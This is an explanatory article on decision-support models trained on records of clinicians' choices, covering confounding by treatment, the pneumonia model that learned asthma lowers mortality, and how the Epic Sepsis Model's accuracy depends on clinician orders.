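# Decision-support AI trained on records of human operators' choices

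## How operators' decisions enter the training data

A decision-support system gives advice to someone who has to act, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, or an engineer setting the controls of a plant. The advice may be an explicit recommendation or only a risk score. Developers commonly train such systems on records of earlier decisions and their outcomes. The operators, who made those decisions, are usually also the people who later receive the advice.

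Operators respond to what they see before the outcome is recorded. For example, a patient who looks ill gets more care, and the recorded outcome reflects that care. A system trained on these records can therefore predict outcomes accurately and still advise badly, because its predictions hold only while operators keep acting as they did, and advice is meant to change how they act.

### What a log contains

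A log records situations, the actions operators took in them, and the outcomes that followed. One row from an intensive care unit might hold a patient's blood pressure and laboratory results at noon, the dose of a drug over the next four hours, and whether the patient survived. The recorded action may not match what the operator did. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that the action column may hold an order rather than its delivery, and *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) treats the medication in the chart as an imperfect stand-in for what the clinician gave.

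The records don't include the behavior policy, which is the rule by which operators chose. It would give the probability of each action in each situation. For example, operators might give a drug to 90% of similar patients. In most places nobody could write the policy down, because it is a mixture of many people's habits, the local protocol, and impressions that nobody records in the chart.

Operators' habits alone can strongly affect their decisions. In *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock*, Soni, Minturn and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors gave the steroid hydrocortisone early in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. Guidelines suggest the drug but leave doctors considerable discretion. Across 5,322 patients in 26 intensive care units of one Pennsylvania health system, 24.3% received it within two days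 of starting drugs to raise their blood pressure. The share of patients who received it ranged from 2.9% to 83.3% among doctors with at least ten such patients, and from 9.5% to 46.2% among units. Some of that spread is noise from small caseloads. Still, after adjustment for severity and other recorded characteristics, the unit accounted for 16.5% of the variation and the individual doctor for 10.1%.

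A survey can show whether two doctors would disagree about the same patient, which a log of their decisions cannot. In *The ICUPASS Study*, Chacko, Kanna and colleagues (2026) gave 83 intensive care staff in the English West Midlands the same ten written cases and asked how likely they were to admit each patient, on a ten-point scale. On one case that an expert panel had classed as a clear admission, the middle half of the senior doctors' answers spanned 6 points. Everyone read the same text, so differences in what they knew about the patient cannot explain the spread.

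Clinicians also act on facts that are hidden from the training data. In *inproTeamED* (Amelung, 2026), nurses and doctors in three German emergency departments said that their overall impression of a patient (facial expression, posture, skin color, alertness) or intuition can be enough to prompt closer monitoring or more tests. The thirteen interviews, ten of them with nurses, establish that such cues exist but provide little evidence of how often they settle a decision.

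The log omits the cues that operators respond to but records the decisions that result. A blood test ordered in the middle of the night, for example, usually means that someone was worried about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that the presence of an order for a laboratory test, whatever the result, was associated with three-year survival for 233 of 272 tests. For 118 of the 174 tests on which they compared the two, the timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did.

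In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how well clinicians' worry about a patient can predict outcomes by itself. They trained models on 42.9 million American hospital admissions, using only administrative data and first-day charges, which list what clinicians ordered and did but contain no test results or vital signs. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A published model that used full records had reached 0.95. The comparison is rough because that model used data from two hospitals and theirs used data from 973. Still, it suggests that much of a respectable AUROC may come from suspicions the doctors already had.

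Checks for data leakage, which look for training on information from the future, will not catch operators' judgment in the input data. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a doctor's order may already be visible at the moment of prediction, so its timestamp gives no reason to exclude it. Judgment can also enter the outcome column, for instance when the start of an illness is recorded as the time of the first antibiotic.

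### Three questions that one log seems to answer

It is easy to ask a log one of these questions and come away with the answer to another:

1. What happens to cases like this one under present practice?
2. What would happen to this case under each available action?
3. What would happen if operators followed the advice?

An ordinary predictive model, trained on situations and outcomes, estimates what happens under present practice. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call this the risk "under current care". A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient instead needs to know the patient's risk with the treatment and the risk without it, which they call potential risks. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this the difference between seeing and doing. They write P(y | x) for the probability of outcome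 y given that someone observed x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y given that someone made x happen.

The arithmetic that connects the three questions is short. Take a group of similar patients. Let r₁ be their risk of death with treatment, r₀ their risk without it, and b the share whom operators treated, which is the behavior policy for that group. If the choice of whom to treat within the group was effectively random, observed mortality is

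b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀

The target policy is the new rule that the system recommends. It replaces b with another share, t, so mortality becomes t·r₁ + (1 − t)·r₀. A model of outcomes under present practice gives b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀ as a single number, but calculating mortality under the target policy requires knowing r₁ and r₀ separately. Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating a target policy's results from old records. It has its own formulas, which researchers have applied to drugs for septic shock.

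*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of trial in cancer care. Randomizing patients to treatments estimates the risk under each treatment, while randomizing groups of clinicians to work with or without a model measures the effect of its advice, including when clinicians ignore it. Checking the model's predictions against new patients treated under the old practice is the accepted gold standard for accuracy, but it estimates neither the risk under each treatment nor the effect of the advice.

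### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's log covers two groups of 1,000 patients each. The numbers are invented.

| | High-risk group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated | 90% | 10% |
| Mortality among the treated | 5% | 4% |
| Mortality among the untreated | 30% | 10% |
| Observed mortality | 7.5% | 9.4% |

In the high-risk group, 45 of the 900 treated patients and 30 of the 100 untreated patients die, for a total of 75 deaths. In the ordinary group, 4 of the 100 treated patients and 90 of the 900 untreated patients die, for a total of 94. The high-risk group has the lower death rate because doctors recognized the danger and treated nearly all of those patients. This is confounding by treatment, in which a risk factor looks harmless because the people who have it got more intensive care.

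Given enough data, a predictor whose only input is the patient's group will output mortality risks of 7.5% and 9.4%. It is perfectly calibrated, because 7.5% of patients in one group die and 9.4% in the other. Its AUROC is a poor 0.53, because observed mortality barely differs between the groups. More measurements might raise the AUROC considerably without correcting the fault.

The hospital then runs short of treatment capacity and uses the predictor to decide who can go without. The predictor ranks the high-risk group as safer, so doctors cut the share of that group they treat from 90% to 10%. Of the 100 who still get treatment, 5 die; of the 900 who do not, 270 die. The group's mortality rises from 7.5% to 27.5%. Even if all 800 freed treatments went to the ordinary group, lowering its mortality to 4.6%, total deaths across both groups would rise from 169 to 321. Unless it is retrained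 on the new records, which brings its own difficulties, the predictor still assigns the high-risk group a risk of 7.5%. The hospital needed to know how much treatment reduces mortality in each group, which is 25 percentage points in the high-risk group and 6 in the ordinary one.

Better calibration would not have helped, as *2-Step Agent* (2026), a paper on how a rational decision-maker learns from a prediction, shows algebraically. Let the outcome be Y = X + N·A + noise, where higher is better, X is a known feature of the patient, A is the amount of treatment (on a scale that can run below zero) and N is its effect per unit. If past treatment averaged μ regardless of X, a perfect predictor based on X alone outputs X + N·μ, which reveals the product of N and μ but not their separate values. For a patient with X = 1, a prediction of 2 is equally consistent with a helpful treatment (N = 1)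 and a past average of 1, or a harmful treatment (N = −1) and a past average of −1. If the true average was 1 but the decision-maker assumes it was −1, they will conclude that the treatment is harmful and withhold it.

Confounding can also make a good treatment look bad. In the septic shock records of Soni and colleagues, 45.7% of the patients who got early hydrocortisone died in hospital, compared with 32.5% of those who did not. Randomized trials suggest that the drug lowers short-term mortality, if anything. The patients who got it were sicker to begin with, and their median peak dose of blood-pressure drugs was two and a half times that of the other patients.

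### What the example takes for granted

The 27.5% figure depends on the assumption that treatment was as good as random within each group, meaning that whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others had no bearing on who would die. This assumption fails if there is an unmeasured confounder, which is something missing from the log that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome, such as the look of a patient's skin.

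Suppose the 100 untreated patients in the high-risk group were the ones whom doctors judged too frail to benefit, and that 30% of them would have died with or without treatment. The other 900 might have had an untreated risk of only 8%. The log would look the same, yet treating only 100 of those 900 would bring the group's mortality to 9.9%. Or suppose doctors had skipped the patients who looked healthiest. The other 900 might then have had an untreated risk of 40%, and the same reduction in treatment would bring mortality to 35.5%. Analysts could not determine which case was true by collecting more data of the same kind.

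In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) analysed records of 22,251 Dutch patients in hospital with Covid-19. For a 75-year-old man with two medical conditions, they estimated a 40% risk of death within 28 days under the care given at the time, and 39% if no patient ever went to intensive care. Withholding intensive care should not improve anyone's chances, and they attributed the result mostly to unmeasured confounding, since their data lacked respiratory rate and oxygen saturation.

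When the missing variable cannot be obtained, an analyst can set a limit on how strong its effect could have been and work out every result compatible with that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, which gives a range rather than a single estimate. If the range is wide, the apparent benefit of a treatment may come entirely from the missing variable. The analyst sets the limit by judgment and cannot confirm it from the log.

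The example also assumes support, or overlap, which means that operators took an action often enough in similar situations for anyone to estimate its results. With 30 deaths among 100 untreated high-risk patients, a 95% confidence interval for their mortality runs from about 21% to 40%. With 3 deaths among 10, it would run from about 7% to 65%. With no untreated patients, the log would hold no information about going without treatment, however many treated patients it contained. Support depends on what the target policy recommends, and Zhao warns that a learned policy may favor rare actions where the data are thinnest. Cautious algorithms that stay close to recorded practice help with this, but they do not remove confounding. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that confounding requires a separate causal adjustment.

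### How prediction models fall into the error

The predictor in the worked example ignored treatment, but the obvious repairs have problems too. Van Geloven and colleagues show that adding treatment as another input can produce misleading results. PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but she should not stop taking the medication. People who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model does not include.

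Another fix is to train only on patients who got the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung support machine. All 58 used data only from patients who had been put on the machine, and in 11 the stated main aim was to help decide which new patients to put on it. The data left out patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable or not sick enough.

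They call such misreadings widespread, but support this with examples rather than a count. Prosepe and colleagues examined 33 Covid-19 prediction models published by early May 2020. Of these, 21 were recommended for deciding whom to treat, without an analysis that could support that use. For another 7, it was unclear what risk the model estimated. Only 5 matched their stated purpose, and all 5 predicted a combined outcome, such as death or admission to intensive care. Those models were produced in a rush at the start of the pandemic, but reporting was also poor in a more settled field. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 articles on predicting cardiovascular disease, published between 1967 and 2013. Ninety-one never mentioned treatment, and only three reported changes in medication during follow-up. Readers of the other 299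 could not tell how many people had stayed healthy because a doctor started them on a drug during the study.

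## Pneumonia triage: a model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh set out to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Hospital treatment cost roughly 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, and patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home. They planned to estimate each patient's risk of death from what a doctor knows in the emergency department, admit those at high risk, and treat the rest as outpatients.

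### The project and its data

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) was the main comparison of methods. The dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 features, such as age, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

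The log contained only patients whom doctors had chosen to admit, so it did not show how anyone would have fared at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) points out that a model trained on these records learns to predict death among inpatients. To use the model to decide whom to send home, the researchers had to assume that patients with very low mortality in hospital would do no worse as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues explicitly made a similar assumption. A trial that sent patients home at random would have tested it, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would have been denied the hospital care they needed.

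The study compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a system that learned if-then rules. Because the goal was to identify low-risk patients, the researchers used each model to select a given share of patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those died. When they selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, regardless of the model. For shares between 10% and 60%, the death rates among selected patients were within one percentage point of each other across all the models.

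The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of patients labeled "low risk" to die. Ambrosino and colleagues tuned the rule-based system to meet this limit by penalizing false "low risk" labels more heavily than false "high risk" ones. At a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labeled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those patients died while under hospital care.

The neural network's advantage looked larger in a second dataset. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used records of 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated at home and others in hospital. They predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for a reason such as respiratory failure. The best neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.85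 for the rule-based system and 0.77 for logistic regression. Part of the regression's gap with the network seems to be an accident of how they built the regression, which scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients and got worse with 1,601.

This dataset included patients treated at home, but nobody could observe how patients would have fared if the network had changed where they were treated. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of the 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 to hospital. The published counts imply that three of the five dire outcomes occurred among those 132 patients (2.3%) and two among the 262 who stayed at home (0.8%). With so few events, the difference may well be chance, but it is also what we would expect if doctors admitted people partly because of signs that the network did not have. Cooper and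 colleagues (2005) estimated that following the network would save the United States about $1.5 billion a year, assuming that all 132 would have fared the same at home.

### The asthma rule

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues report that one of the learned rules assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Caruana was a member of the original project. Doctors regard asthma as a danger in pneumonia, yet the pattern in the log was real. According to the paper, doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. This is confounding by treatment, as in the two-group example, with asthmatics as the high-risk group. A triage system built on the pattern might have sent them home, removing the care that had kept their mortality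 low.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many asthmatics went to intensive care, and intensive care admission is not among the 46 features. Doctors may also have hospitalized asthmatics with milder pneumonia than they would have required for other people, which would lower mortality among asthmatic inpatients even if everyone got the same treatment. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found a similar gap among 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis. Of the 125 with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. These are raw percentages and the asthma group is small, but admission to intensive care alone cannot explain the difference. Whatever its cause, the low mortality among hospitalized asthmatics in the pneumonia records was no reason to treat them at home.

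The neural network had surely learned the pattern too. The team could have repaired it for asthma, for example by removing the asthma feature, retraining without asthmatic patients, or recording every asthmatic as a death. But they worried about patterns nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend against admitting them. Nobody could find such patterns by reading the network's roughly 600 weights. The team could have changed one entry in a patient's record and watched the output, but a network's response to asthma can depend on every other entry, so testing some patients would not show how the output would change for the rest.

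The researchers therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, but it stored the pattern in a single weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

### How the additive model works

Logistic regression is readable because each feature adds a fixed amount per unit to the risk score. Real risks often don't rise in straight lines, however. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which allows each feature a curve of any shape, and added interactions between selected pairs of features:

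log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for features i and j together, which a heat map can display. Researchers call this a "glass-box" model because a reader can look up all the amounts that go into a prediction and add them up.

The algorithm first fits the single-feature curves, using many small decision trees. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and keeps the best few. Cross-validation, which tests each choice on patients left out of the fitting, selected 10 pairs. Adding these to the 46 curves gave the model 56 terms. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients, which smooths the curves and shows roughly how uncertain each one is.

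The additive model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. In the 1990s the neural network had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these records, so the additive model roughly matched the neural network.

The second curve the paper discusses is for asthma, and it slopes the wrong way, with asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of this effect in a later fit to the same records. Asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, or about −0.22 on the model's log-odds scale. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10.9%, the average in the records, that lowers the prediction to 8.9%. Someone editing the model can delete the asthma term, which returns the prediction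 to about 10.9%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Changing −0.22 to +0.22, for example, gives 13.2%. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

Like asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease lowered the model's predicted odds of death, by more than 30% and by 18% respectively. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed editing both terms if further investigation confirmed this. The curves also showed that heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients and never as a value between 40 and 120, because the database used zero for both normal and missing values.

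### Finding operators' thresholds in mortality curves

The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement explained the first, and whether the second came from doctors treating the very old differently or was just noise. Lengerich and colleagues searched for such jumps systematically. The danger of an illness seldom changes abruptly at a round number, but treatment often does, because guidelines and habits rely on round numbers.

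In the earlier formula for observed mortality, b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀, the share treated (b) and the risks with and without treatment (r₁ and r₀) can all vary with a laboratory value x. If both risks change smoothly but doctors start treating many more patients at x = c, so that b jumps by Δb, observed mortality changes abruptly by Δb·(r₁(c) − r₀(c)), a drop if the treatment helps. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, b rises gradually, and mortality can climb with x, peak and then decline as treatment becomes more common. Where it declines, sicker patients die less often than healthier ones, a pattern that Lengerich and colleagues call paradoxical. They produced both shapes in simulations that combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold.

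They then searched the pneumonia dataset from the 1980s and three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The MIMIC versions covered 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations.

Their test for a jump compares two versions of a fitted curve, one that keeps the step at the candidate threshold and one that replaces it with a straight line between the neighboring points. The test statistic is the log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes under the stepped curve minus that under the straightened one, so a large positive value favors a real jump. To find paradoxical stretches, they compute the sign of the slope at each point of a curve and run an algorithm that detects where it changes. They count peaks and ignore valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range. Refitting the model on 100 resamples gives confidence intervals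 for both tests.

The most striking peak in risk involves creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Two standard severity scores for intensive care, APACHE II and SOFA, have a cutoff at 3.5 mg/dL. Under APACHE II, risk only rises with creatinine. In the newest MIMIC data, however, risk was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis and closer monitoring protect patients with the highest levels, and that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from the same care.

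The dialysis data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Some patients with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and may be in intensive care for an unrelated reason, whereas a level of 4 may mean that the kidneys are failing now. That difference could produce a peak even if dialysis had no effect on survival. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would take prospective studies. Their plot of dialysis use against creatinine shows a small part of the behavior policy. Researchers working on heart-lung support for children have fitted readable models to the policy itself.

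In all three versions of MIMIC, the risk of death peaked at moderately high sodium levels. Risk rose once sodium exceeded 145 mEq/L, the top of the healthy range, but declined from 150, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Any accurate model trained on these records would rank severe cases of high sodium as safer than moderate ones.

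Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 in the older data smoothed out in the newer data, although one at 80 remained. A steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen, another kidney marker, also largely flattened. A model trained on the older records would still reflect habits that doctors had since changed.

### Limits of editing a curve

Someone editing the model can fix only what looks wrong. Asthma stood out because the model showed it lowering the risk of death. Suppose a condition triples the odds of death without treatment, but good treatment reduces that increase to 30%. The model would still show the condition raising the risk, so nobody would be surprised, but it would badly understate the danger of withholding treatment.

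Even patterns with the wrong sign can escape notice. The 1990s team had readable models throughout but did not recognize the problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease. Such patterns are harder to spot in larger models. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. They accept that experts cannot examine so many terms carefully and suggest sorting them by importance. If importance is measured by a term's contribution to AUROC, a pattern that endangers a small group of patients could rank low.

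Experts can also misread a curve. Caruana and colleagues call one feature "history of chest pain", which suggests heart disease. Cooper and colleagues (1997) list it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when breathing that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. A protective effect looks much stranger for a history of chest pain than for pleuritic chest pain, so the label could determine whether someone edits the term.

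The automated tests reduce the need for an expert to inspect the curves, but only for features with many values. A yes-or-no feature such as asthma has too few values to form a peak, and neither test would detect a curve that treatment had only flattened.

Even when the editor is right about the sign, the size of the correction is a guess. For the asthmatic patient above, deleting the term gives a risk of 10.9%, reversing it gives 13.2%, and setting it to a full point on the log-odds scale would give 24.9%. The log can't be used to choose among these as estimates of the risk at home, because it includes no patients who were treated at home. The other 55 terms also still describe risk in hospital. Removing asthma before training would shift the remaining curves, because the features are correlated, and wheezing or chronic lung disease could absorb some of asthma's apparent benefit.

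In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed testing the model's advice directly by randomizing clinicians to work with or without it, then comparing patient outcomes and the number of patients treated at home. In 2005 they cited a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Because clinicians could overrule the prediction, the trial does not show that a model could safely make the decision alone.

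Caruana and colleagues do not present their curves as causal. They argue that developers usually cannot randomize care ethically and must learn from existing records, and that a readable model at least lets a doctor find the asthma term before it harms anyone. Lengerich and colleagues add that models trained on such records routinely learn these patterns, whether or not anyone can see them. The argument for preferring a readable model is hard to fault on the pneumonia data, where the readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones tested beside it. But a hospital that wanted to use the edited version for admissions would still need to know what happens to patients treated at home.

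## The Epic Sepsis Model: predictions that follow doctors' suspicions

In the pneumonia records, doctors' decisions affected the outcomes that the models learned to predict. Such decisions can also enter a model's inputs, and the model then looks more accurate than it really is at the stage when it could still help a doctor. A well-studied example is a warning system for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague.

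Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version is a logistic regression trained on records from three health care organizations. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it scores each patient's record from 0 to 100, and a score above a threshold the hospital chooses triggers an alert. The model estimates only who is at risk, unlike systems that recommend drug doses for septic shock.

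### How a suspicion becomes a high score

The first version's inputs include antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score can rise because of the doctor's suspicion. This can make a model look much more useful than it is. As an extreme, invented example, suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Before the diagnosis is certain, doctors order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, for 45 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model that outputs 1 if there is a culture order and 0 otherwise has an AUROC of 0.90, but it gives doctors no information beyond their own orders. Just before the orders, it outputs 0 for everyone and its AUROC is 0.5.

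Real test orders can be very informative about a patient's prognosis. In the Boston records that Agniel and colleagues studied, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 p.m. did better even with abnormal results, with 93.0% surviving if the count was low and 91.4% if it was high. Survival was only 78.9% among patients who had a normal count less than a day after a previous test. Whether patients were in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the time-of-day pattern.

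Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should model this signal rather than discard it as noise. That makes sense when estimating survival from old records, because the researcher wasn't there when the doctor ordered the test. But a doctor who orders a test at 4 a.m. learns nothing from a score that rises because of the order.

### The dispute over the original model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical center. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of patients.

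The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but said its definition trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Clinicians miss some cases, so a model trained this way learns to miss them too.

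In a public reply that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had reported that it caught only 7% of patients with sepsis whom clinicians missed. Both figures seem to describe the same patients, since 183 is 7% of 2,552.

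### Moving the cutoff to before treatment

The 2021 test excluded scores produced after a patient met the sepsis criteria, but doctors often act sooner. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined the effect of also excluding scores produced after doctors had begun to act. The study used 77,582 adult hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020. Patients counted as having sepsis if they met either the CDC's surveillance definition or Medicare's, which requires two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 hospitalizations (4.9%).

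The researchers treated orders for blood cultures, antibiotics, intravenous fluids, or lactate tests as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers counted a patient as flagged if the highest score during the hospitalization, before a given cutoff time, was at least 6, the hospital's alert threshold.

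| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the hospitalizations are the same in every row. The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from after the diagnosis, when the patient's record is full of evidence of sepsis and its treatment. The 0.62 is for scores from before the patient met the formal criteria, though the doctor may already have suspected sepsis by then. The 0.47 is for scores from before anyone had acted on the patient's condition. An alert could have drawn attention to the patient in that period, but the model did no better than chance.

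Of the individual orders, blood cultures made the most difference to the AUROC, which was 0.53 for scores from before the culture order and 0.61 for scores from before the fluid order. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

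But copying doctors probably explains less than half of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less data. The median sepsis case had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when the patient met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Since this drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, it suggests that about 0.06 of the drop for Epic's model came from the orders and the rest from predicting earlier with less information.

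The length of patients' stays may also have lowered the AUROC. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, whereas the others typically stayed for 86 hours. If the researchers took the other patients' highest scores from the whole stay, as they appear to have done, those patients had far more chances to reach a high score. The AUROC could then fall below 0.5 even if the model had some ability to predict sepsis. The model still gave poor early warning, because it flagged only 20% of sepsis cases before the first order, and that figure does not depend on the other patients.

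Even when the researchers ignored diagnostic tests and included all scores from before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was only 0.55. The strictest cutoff may be too strict, because lactate tests were the first order in 47.1% of sepsis cases, and an alert that arrives after the lactate test but before the antibiotics might still speed up treatment.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

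Two teams have tested the new version using scores from before clinicians acted, and it did much better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Across the systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 using scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning time before that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The original model did worse on the same encounters, so easier patients don't fully explain the improvement.

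Alerts from the new version were live during that study, which could have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, and repeated Kamran's test under three definitions of sepsis. Accuracy barely changed when they excluded scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics. However, under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89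 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues conclude that there was no significant degradation, but this exception deserves some weight because lactate was the most common first order in the Michigan data.

An AUROC near 0.9 also overstates how well the model separates patients whom doctors find hard to tell apart. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, so their AUROC of 0.47 is not directly comparable with the newer results.

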